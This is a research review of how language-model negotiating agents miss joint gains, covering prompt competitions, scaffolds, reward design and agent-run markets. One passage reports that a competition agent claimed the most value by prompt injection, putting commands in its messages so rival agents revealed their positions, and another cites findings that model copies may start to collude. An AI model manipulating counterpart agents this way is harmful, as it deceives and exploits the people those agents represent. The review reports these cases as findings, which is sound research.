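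As in the test for negotiators, some disputes should contain no useful trade. Building on Thompson and Kim's experiment, researchers could also give a model two versions of the same conversation, one friendly and one hostile, with identical information about the parties' priorities. If the model proposed less efficient settlements for the hostile version, it would be making the same mistake as the human observers.

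Raiffa's idea offers a shorter test that needs only one answer from the model. The researchers could show the model a signed agreement at the midpoint, along with both sides' private accounts, and ask whether any change would benefit both sides.

Existing studies could also provide some of this evidence without new conversations. SoCRATES already has weights for each topic and would only need to add how much each party values the options within it. Hale and Gratch have the stated priorities and final terms for all 50 mediated disputes that ended in agreement, 29 with the AI mediator and 21 with a person. Dividing the joint points in each settlement by the largest total available would show whether the AI mediator helped people reach better deals or only more of them.

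## Whether prompts, scaffolds or training close the gap

Someone using a language model to negotiate can give it better instructions, add a scaffold that makes it keep notes and plan between messages, or train it further. These remedies address different causes of a poor deal. Telling an agent to be friendly doesn't tell it what the employer's priorities are, but a scaffold that records them might correct a false belief about them. Training can change almost anything about how a model bargains, including how hard it pushes for its own share.

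### Warm and dominant prompts

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their prompts. They held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. The chair negotiations were only about price, while the lease and job negotiations allowed trades between issues.

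GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). In the lease and job negotiations, agents with warmer prompts earned more points and created more value, mainly because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warmer agents earned fewer points, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created.

Warmth therefore seems to prevent breakdowns more than it helps agents find trades. If a warm agent in the job offer closes 90% of its negotiations at the midpoint and a cold one closes 60%, their average joint gains are 63 and 42, even though neither has found a trade. The result partly resembles the MBA experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, in which empathetic recruiters let the candidates take all the extra value.

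Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues write in one place that this reduced joint value, and in another that dominance had no significant effect on it. These results are all correlations, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways.

The prompt with the best overall results had its agent reason step by step before the talks about its goals, the value of each issue, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities, and then compare several strategies. The agent reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. Thinking about the other side's priorities could weaken a fixed-pie belief, and working out the value of each issue could prevent arithmetic errors. But this was a single entry in a competition, and its prompt also included safeguards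 to stop other agents from reading its plans, so the step-by-step reasoning may not explain all of its results.

The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages to make other agents reveal their positions. It then pressured them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. The other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with.

An earlier experiment suggests that a tough personality has less of an advantage when trades are possible. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) used prompts to give copies of GPT-4 Turbo ten personalities, such as high or low agreeableness. Some pairs divided $100. Others divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crêpes, which were worth $1, $2 and $3 each to one side and $3, $2 and $1 to the other. Splitting everything evenly was worth $60 in total to the two sides,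 while giving each side all of its favourite item raised the total to $80.

When a disagreeable agent and an agreeable one reached a deal on how to split the $100, the disagreeable agent got $67 if it made the first offer and $59 if it responded to one. The results were much closer to equal when the agents divided the food. The agreeable agents' best deals were close to the Pareto frontier, and the disagreeable agents were less successful at moving towards it.

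### A template for trades

Cosentino and colleagues tried a more specific instruction in the car sale. Before each offer, both agents had to name a term to concede, a term to request in return, and a package combining the two. The template was meant for agents that can identify which terms matter to the other side but concede them without getting anything in return. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions.

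| | Distance to Pareto frontier: no template | Distance to Pareto frontier: template | Failed talks: no template | Failed talks: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists of priorities | 0.084 | 0.095 | 5% | 5% |
| Both sides had lists | 0.053 | 0.058 | 13% | 20% |

The template did not bring the deals closer to the frontier. Among agents with lists, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, although a difference of seven negotiations in 100 could be due to chance.

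Cosentino and colleagues think the agents could propose sensible individual trades but couldn't coordinate a series of them. In one negotiation, the buyer proposed a reasonable package and the seller replied with another that interfered with it. For example, a buyer might offer to wait longer for delivery in return for a luxury interior, and the seller might reply by offering a service plan in return for a larger down payment. Both trades may be good, but the agents would then have two unfinished packages and no agreement on the interior.

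The template also works poorly for compatible issues. If the candidate and the employer want the same office, they only need to agree on it. An agent that has to ask for something with every concession may present agreeing to that office as a concession and demand something in return. This could have happened in the car sale, where the two sides' preferences for a model or colour sometimes matched by chance.

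### Notes and plans between messages

Zhu and colleagues built a scaffold for PieArena with two modules that run before every message. The other side can't see their output. The state-tracking module summarises what each side has offered, the best complete package the other side has proposed, and how much the other side seems to care about each issue. It must label each of these priorities as stated or as a hypothesis, and must not invent facts. These rules should discourage an agent from assuming that the pie is fixed.

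The planning module turns these notes into a goal, tactics and a draft offer for the next message. Its instructions include conceding on issues that matter little to the agent but a lot to the other side, resisting offers worse than one the other side has already made, and accepting a deal that is good enough.

The table shows the effect on SnyderMed, the job negotiation in which pairs of business students averaged an efficiency of 0.874. The last two columns give the chance that a randomly chosen deal with the added modules is more efficient than a randomly chosen deal without them, so 50% means no effect. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

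| Model | Efficiency: no scaffold | Efficiency: full scaffold | Tracking alone is better | Full scaffold is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 52% | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 61% | 89%* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 | 94%* | 89%* |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 | 68% | 71%* |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 73%* | 78%* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 55% | 86%* |
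| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 62% | 83%* |

Without the scaffold, six of the 13 models in PieArena did significantly worse than the students, and with it none did. GPT-5's performance barely changed because it had little room to improve.

The models may have missed trades for different reasons. Grok 4.1 Fast improved about as much with tracking alone as with the full scaffold, so it had probably lost track of what the other side wanted or never worked it out. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 3 improved little with tracking alone but a lot once they also had a plan. This fits the view that a model can have the information it needs and fail to act on it.

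However, Zhu and colleagues did not test planning without tracking, so a plan alone might have worked just as well. The planning instructions also tell the agent what kind of trade to look for, which could correct a fixed-pie belief or help a model that didn't have one.

The scaffold can also overload a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly with tracking alone but not with the full scaffold. When Claude negotiated several issues with other models, it calculated its own score correctly 80% of the time without the scaffold and 57% with it. GPT-4.1 accepted less than its walk-away value in about 10% of its deals with the scaffold and 3% without it.

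A scaffold that raises the joint gain may not help its owner much if everyone else has one too. In the scenarios with several issues, Claude Opus 4.5's average share of the joint gain fell from 58.9% when no agent had the scaffold to 50.8% when all of them did.

### Why the scaffold helped and the template did not

The template and the scaffold's planning module both told agents to trade, but only the scaffold led to better deals. One likely reason is that the scaffold kept a record of both sides' offers and the best package so far, so an agent could build on a good proposal from two messages earlier, while the template only prompted agents for a new trade before each offer. The scaffold also told agents when to stop bargaining and accept, whereas an agent that must name a new demand before every offer may keep asking for more.

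However, the two experiments used different models, cases and measures of success. A deal on the Pareto frontier can still have low efficiency, so a remedy could raise efficiency without moving deals closer to the frontier. The difference in measures can't fully explain the template's failure, because the two informed sides' combined score didn't rise either (1.165 without the template and 1.159 with it). Testing both remedies on the same model and case would give a clearer answer.

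The closest human counterpart to the scaffold is the instruction to consider the other side's thoughts. In the experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, that instruction raised efficiency from 0.83 to 0.92, much as the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's efficiency from 0.80 to 0.90. The similarity may be a coincidence, because only one person in each pair received the instruction, whereas both copies of the model had the scaffold. The scaffold's template is more like a form to fill in than like the case comparisons that Loewenstein and colleagues used to teach students to trade.

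### What a reward can teach

Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model negotiates many times, receives a score for each result and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores.

Researchers were training negotiating agents well before ChatGPT. Cosentino and colleagues credit Lewis and colleagues (2017) with showing that agents could learn to negotiate in ordinary language and did better when they planned ahead. Those agents divided books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. In 2023, Fu and colleagues had models haggle over a single item and learn from another model's feedback. Some models got better prices, but an agent can't learn to trade between issues by negotiating over a single price.

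What an agent learns depends on what the score rewards. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) adapts the game with books, hats and balls so that the same negotiation can be cooperative, partly competitive or strictly competitive. A simple formula covers all three cases:

- Reward = own points + λ × the other side's points

The agent is rewarded only for its own points if λ is 0, for both sides' total if λ is 1, and for its lead over the other side if λ is −1. The table shows these rewards for an agent that represents the candidate in the job offer.

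| Deal | Candidate / employer | Own gain (λ = 0) | Joint gain (λ = 1) | Lead (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle on everything | 35 / 35 | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Best trade | 50 / 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Best trade plus two levels of remote days | 60 / 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Candidate gets their way on everything | 70 / 10 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

An agent rewarded for its lead over the employer gets 0 for both the midpoint and the best trade, so it has no reason to prefer the trade. This reward would teach fixed-pie thinking even where the pie can grow. An agent rewarded for its own gain benefits from finding the trade, but benefits even more from pushing the employer down to 10 points, if the employer will accept that.

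Training can also give a model feedback that people rarely get from ordinary negotiations. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, a model negotiates the same scenario several times, and the method compares each score with the average. If seven of eight attempts end at 35 points and one ends at 50, the average is about 37, and training makes the approach that scored 50 more likely. But if all eight end at 35, the model learns nothing from them. It would therefore be hard for GRPO to remove a fixed-pie belief strong enough to stop a model from ever proposing the higher-scoring trade.

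### Training for one's own gain

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to haggle over second-hand goods. Trial and error alone failed because the model rarely made an ambitious opening offer, so the researchers first had to train it on examples of good bargaining.

Researchers trained separate copies of the model on six games and scored each copy from 0 to 1 on its own results. The last column shows how the copy trained on marketplace purchases did in all six games.

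| Game | What the sides negotiate | Before training | Trained on this game | Trained on marketplace purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.558 |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.464 |
| Job Interview | Five terms of a job | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.371 |
| Craigslist | One price | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.502 |
| Marketplace | One price | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
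| Calendar | One meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.268 |

Training helped most in the two price games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It helped less in the games with several issues, but still brought the model close to much larger models. In the job interview game, it scored 0.594, about the same as GPT-5.5's 0.590.

Learning to haggle over marketplace prices made the model much better at the other price game but, more worryingly, worse at the job interview (last column), where it could have traded between issues. Training on meeting times, in a game that set the two sides' preferences against each other, lowered the job interview score even further, to 0.311. Practice on fixed pies may have taught the model to treat every negotiation as one. But training on meeting times also lowered the score in the Craigslist price game, from 0.318 to 0.167, so the model may instead have lost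 general bargaining skills. Asking each copy to fill in the other side's payoff table would help distinguish these explanations.

In the games with several issues, Hua and colleagues adjusted the reward so that it rose steeply around the result of a fair and efficient deal. In the job offer, that deal gives each side 50 points. If the candidate's points are divided by their maximum of 70, a score of 35 would earn a reward of about 0.29, a score of 50 about 0.61 and a score of 60 about 0.83. The model is therefore strongly rewarded for finding the trade, which resembles the human remedy of showing negotiators the other side's payoff table afterwards. But a score of 60 comes at the employer's expense, so the reward also encourages the model to keep claiming points after it has found the trade.

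Hua and colleagues also tried a scaffold in which the model inferred the other side's preferences, acted, and then predicted the other side's next move. It helped only when they trained the model on examples of this reasoning, whereas PieArena's scaffold helped several larger models without training. Skill at predicting the next move was associated with better results, but skill at inferring preferences was not, which fits the car sale results.

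These scores measure the agent's own result, so they don't show what happened to the other side. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, measured both sides' results. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten issues each. The reward was the seller's own score, with a penalty for failing to agree. Each trained seller then met buyers played by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1,152 negotiations.

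The researchers also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the model. The table shows the change in average score from the untrained model to the trained one, counting only negotiations that both completed. A score of 0 is a side's worst possible contract and 1 is its best.

| Model size | Learning rate | Seller | Buyer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
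| 4.5 billion | Lower | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 4.5 billion | Higher | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | Lower | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 12 billion | Higher | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Lower | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 31 billion | Higher | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the lower rate, the two larger sellers gained almost entirely at the buyer's expense, and the small changes in the combined buyer and seller scores could be due to chance. At the higher rate, about half of the sellers' gain came from the buyer and the rest was new value. The reward was the same at both rates, so rewarding an agent for its own gain doesn't by itself determine how much value it creates. However, Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and another run might give a different mix.

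The larger sellers gained mostly on terms where the two sides wanted opposite things, such as price. They also learned to make detailed opening offers. The largest model named specific terms in its first message 26% of the time before training and 99.7% after training at the higher rate. A detailed first offer can work as an anchor, as opening prices did in the car sale. These sellers seem to have learned mainly to claim value, and the new value they created may have been a side effect.

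Reinforcement learning can also help agents close deals over a single price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the model earns part of its reward for following the rules of the negotiation, so it has something to learn from before it can reach deals. If an agent loses money on a deal, it gets no reward for the outcome but isn't directly penalized. According to Tabacof and Joglekar, reinforcement learning in that study restored the agreement rate but reduced the agents' gains.

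### Training for joint gain

Rewarding joint gain instead removes the incentive to push hard for a larger share, but it can make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose the employer's agent is trained only to maximize joint gain, and the candidate falsely tells it that remote days are worth up to 60 points to them instead of 20. The agent calculates that conceding every issue would give the candidate 110 points and the employer 10, for a total of 120, while the best trade would total only 100. It therefore concedes everything. The candidate really gets 70 points, and the employer gets 10 instead of the 50 it would have received from the trade. The true joint gain is 80, so the agent also achieves less joint gain than the trade would have produced.

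Such an agent can accept a deal that is worse for its owner than walking away. If the employer has another candidate worth 20 points, its agent should refuse a deal worth 10. But the deal also gives the first candidate 70 points, which leaves the two sides together 60 points better off than if they walked away, so the agent accepts.

No published experiment appears to have measured how much an agent trained for joint gain loses to a dishonest opponent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related test in which an agent trained for its own reward played a game called Trust-and-Split. It learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that accepted misleading proposals and did not learn during the experiment. It could not exploit agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. Those agents rewarded cooperation and punished attempts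 to take advantage, in a strategy similar to tit-for-tat, so the selfish agent did best by cooperating. An agent that responds this way could be safer to send into a negotiation than one that always tries to increase joint gain.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to settle conflicts between opposing values. Two copies of Qwen3-14B played opposed personas, such as one that wanted to cut costs and one that wanted the best quality, and had up to seven turns to resolve a dilemma. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed, then scored their solution from 0 to 5 on how well it served "collective agency", a broad goal that includes knowledge, benevolence and the ability to act. If they failed to agree, they scored 0.

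During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 compared final answers to new dilemmas and preferred the trained model's conflict resolution to the original model's 57 to 63% of the time, depending on how the models generated their answers. A model trained towards the same goal without negotiation won only 40 to 42% of its comparisons with the original. Training towards a shared good apparently did not by itself improve the model's conflict resolution.

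The dilemmas had no payoff tables, so these results, like the consensus scores for mediators, can't show whether joint gain rose. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

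## What missed trades mean when many agents bargain

The candidate and the employer in the job offer can deal only with each other, so neither benefits from a trade that both overlook. In a market, someone who gets a poor offer can try another partner. Participants in Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale's refrigerator market could do this, and their deals moved closer to the full trade as they gained experience. A market of language models might correct errors in the same way. But it could also multiply them, because thousands of people may negotiate through copies of one model, and each copy may overlook the same trade.

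### An office market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let agents trade their belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings on the company's Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

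Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In one of the all-Opus versions, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged their goods according to those deals.

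In the mixed versions, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed version and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences matter. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

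The price differences measure value claiming, since the seller's extra $27 for the bike was the buyer's loss. The additional deals are better evidence about missed trades, because a deal that both owners welcome creates a joint gain. But an Opus agent may have sold to a buyer who would otherwise have bought from a Haiku agent, so the whole market may have gained fewer deals than the comparison suggests.

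People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Larrick and Wu's explanation of why negotiators don't learn from experience applies here too, since someone who gets $38 for a bike has no way of knowing that $65 was possible.

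In one of the all-Opus versions, a participant called Rowan wanted a bike, and his agent offered to add some paintings or Halloween decorations to the payment. Another agent asked $75 for a bike, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. An agent that believed in a fixed pie would have had little reason to offer the paintings, but in the published exchange Rowan's agent didn't ask whether the seller wanted one, and the seller's agent didn't mention them either.

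### Agents that barely know their owners

One participant's agent judged his taste well but didn't know what he owned, and it bought him the exact snowboard he already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of ignorance in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and traded on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

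The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

An accuracy of 61% could still lead to many bad swaps. Suppose two agents are considering a swap, and each has a 61% chance of knowing which of the two books its owner prefers. If each owner is equally likely to prefer either book and the agents' errors are independent, only 37% of the swaps they agree on will please both owners. Another 48% will please only one owner, and 15% will please neither. The actual harm is probably smaller, because an agent is most likely to confuse two books that its owner likes about equally.

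Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners. This problem didn't arise in the resource markets described earlier, where every agent knew exactly what each unit was worth to its own side.

An agent that doesn't know its own side's priorities can't logroll, because it can't tell which issue to give way on. In the job offer, suppose the candidate's agent has the candidate's priorities backwards and thinks remote days are worth up to 40 points and salary up to 20.

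| Package | Agent's estimate for the candidate | Candidate's real points | Employer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle on everything | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Top salary, no remote days, best location | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest salary, most remote days, best location | 50 | 30 | 30 |

If the employer proposes the best package, the agent rejects it as worse than the midpoint. It then asks for the lowest salary and the most remote days instead, which the employer refuses. Asking the candidate a single question would help the agent, but learning more about the employer would not.

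Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the earlier Project Deal, where telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

Instructions may still matter a little. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, reports that agents told to be ruthless in the book market did slightly better than others. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could bring its owner one. According to the same account, Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. Each question would take the user's time but could reveal priorities that a five-minute chat had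 missed.

### Auctions in which profitable trades fail

The agents in the book market knew too little, but Erdogan and colleagues found the opposite problem in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit of a good. They submitted their prices simultaneously, one each, and could not revise them. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

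The researchers ran 30 such markets with each of ten models. At one level of information, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. At another, they also knew the exact values and costs. The table shows what share of the largest possible joint gain the agents reached when the same model played all six roles.

| Model | With rankings | With exact values | Change in points |
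|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% | −35.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% | −30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% | −19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% | −1.6 |

The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 agents would have captured more than 99% of the available gains. But their bids and asks were too far apart. With exact values, sellers asked for higher markups over their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

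To see why this prevents trades, suppose the buyers value the good at 90, 80 and 70, and the sellers' costs are 30, 40 and 50. The three pairs can gain 60, 40 and 20, for a total of 120. In the table, every buyer bids below its value by some amount, and every seller asks above its cost by the same amount.

| Amount each agent holds out for | First pair: bid / ask | Second pair: bid / ask | Third pair: bid / ask | Joint gain | Efficiency |
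|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 / 35 | 75 / 45 | 65 / 55 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 75 / 45 | 65 / 55 | 55 / 65 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 65 / 55 | 55 / 65 | 45 / 75 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 55 / 65 | 45 / 75 | 35 / 85 | 0 | 0.00 |

Each agent has a reason to hold out for a better price. In the first row, the third pair trades at 60 and each side gains 10. If only the buyer lowers its bid, from 65 to 56, it pays 55.50 and gains 14.50. If only the seller raises its ask, from 55 to 64, it also gains 14.50. If both do this, the bid is below the ask, so they don't trade and neither gains anything. Knowing each other's exact values makes such prices more tempting, because the buyer can see that the seller's cost is 50 and the seller can see that the buyer would pay 70.

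With the same information, all six agents could also name a price of 60. Every pair would then trade, and nobody could do better by changing only their own price. But any common price from 50 to 70 would work equally well, and the agents can't talk before they choose one. The losses that Erdogan and colleagues measured therefore apply to an auction with a single round of sealed prices. Agents who can reply to each other, as in Project Deal, might recover some of the failed trades.

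Agents with exact values can see that a trade would benefit both sides but lose it by pressing for a larger share of the gain, so these failures don't come from fixed-pie thinking. The effect was strongest where a missed trade lost the agents the most. When even the least profitable pair had a wide margin, exact values reduced the number of completed trades for nine of the ten models and didn't change it for Sonnet 5. When that margin was narrow, exact values increased the number for several models, perhaps because agents could see how little room they had.

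Erdogan and colleagues also combined different models in the same auctions. All six combinations did worse with exact values, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points on average. The table shows the changes by the margin of the least profitable pair.

| Models | Narrow margin | Medium margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | −12.7 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −2.1 | −11.3 | −17.9 |
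| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | −7.2 | −17.0 | −16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −2.1 | +1.0 | −15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −1.0 | −7.3 | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | −1.0 | −16.9 | −10.2 |

Sonnet 5 lost little when it dealt only with copies of itself, but its auctions with Grok 4.3 lost much more. An owner who picks a moderate agent can still miss profitable trades because each trade depends on both sides' prices.

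Auctions also limit what agents can propose. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces how the main constraint on market design has moved from traders' rationality to the number of dimensions in which they can report their preferences. If a market accepts only prices, an agent can't offer to give up remote days for a higher salary, so the market would miss that trade even if every agent had noticed the opportunity.

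### Many pairs do not make a market

Some of the largest studies of bargaining agents consist of many separate conversations between two agents. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) announced research on which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain. That research is probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, which has the same numbers of models and negotiations. The study paired DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 as buyer and seller in all 25 possible combinations, including each model with a copy of itself, and each pair bargained over the same 600 product listings.

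Those negotiations can show which models get good prices and close deals reliably, but not whether a market corrects missed trades, because the agents bargained only over price and could not leave for a better partner.

Rankings from paired negotiations may also not predict how a model will do against different opponents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in all 1,440 negotiations with one another, but how well a model did depended partly on its opponent. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the gain. Because both agents had the same habits, that figure doesn't measure how strong GPT-5.2 is as a buyer.

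*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) comes closer to a market, since each model runs a simulated business for a year and can choose among hundreds of suppliers. The 48 honest suppliers that conceded least made up 11% of all honest suppliers but received only 4.8% of the money spent with honest suppliers. Suppliers that held out for more therefore lost business, which an experiment with only two agents could not have shown. They may still have earned more on each sale, so holding out was not necessarily a mistake.

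Experience did not seem to help the buying agents much. When buying the same item from the same supplier again, 16 of the 18 models paid more than they would have if the prices they had already won were randomly reordered. No model got a supplier to sell at cost. The choice of model affected negotiation scores more than the type of supplier did, with a spread of 0.204 between models and 0.051 between supplier types, which agrees with what Anthropic found.

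Researchers can use Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, an open-source environment in which simulated customer and business agents negotiate and transact, to study larger markets. To detect missed trades in such a market, they would need to let agents bargain over more than price, and they would need to know what each term is worth to both sides.

### Cheaper bargaining and shared errors

The economic case for agents is that bargaining takes time, so people skip many trades that would benefit them. Suppose two colleagues could together gain $6 by trading a used book, but haggling would take $5 worth of each person's time, so they sensibly don't trade. If agents could haggle for a few cents, even a deal that captured only 70% of the gain would leave the pair about $4 better off. Agents that often miss part of the joint gain could therefore still leave people better off than having no deal.

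Anthropic suggests that agents like those in Project Deal might increase the gains from trade in this way, and 46% of the participants it asked said they would pay for such a service. But this benefit is an inference, because Anthropic did not compare the market with one in which the same people traded for themselves. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company.

Such markets may be unreliable because the agents' errors may not be independent. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of missing the best package in the job offer, and always proposes that package if it sees it. The table compares agents whose errors are independent with copies that either all miss the package or all see it.

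| Agents who could propose the trade | All miss it: independent errors | All miss it: identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 30% |

Adding agents to a market reduces missed trades if their errors are independent, because one agent will usually find a trade that the others miss, but it doesn't help if they all make the same errors. Copies of the same model should fall somewhere in between, because they see different payoff tables and conversations, and their answers vary between runs.

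In tests by Zhu and colleagues, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 kept making similar deals, which suggests that copies can repeat an error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to unwanted results when many agents interact. 一水 (2026) reports in *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* that the same research found copies of one model to be so similar that they may all make the same mistake or quickly start to collude. These findings don't concern trades between issues, so applying them to missed joint gains is an inference.

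Using a variety of models should fix only some errors. An agent built on another company's model may notice that both sides want the same office location. In the double auctions, however, agents on both sides demanded too much, and combining different models did not fix that. Shared errors do have one advantage, because a company that finds a mistake in its model can correct every copy at once, while each person has to learn separately to look for trades.

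Someone first has to notice the mistake, though, and Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects people to see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents. He argues that asking whether a single model behaves well is too narrow in such a world. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agent markets to improve coordination but also to risk wider inequality and economic instability. The unnoticed losses of Haiku's users are measured evidence of unequal prices, which are only part of this concern. Nobody appears to have measured how many joint gains a whole market misses because its agents share a blind spot.

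To find out why agents miss trades, researchers could run the same multi-issue market twice, once with copies of one model and once with several models of similar ability. They would give every agent its owner's exact priorities, so that missing information could not affect the result. They would then keep separate counts of the profitable trades that no agent proposed and those that one agent proposed and another refused. If the market of copies left more trades unproposed, the copies would probably share a blind spot. If the two markets differed only in how many proposals the agents refused, the more likely cause would be agents holding out for a larger share.
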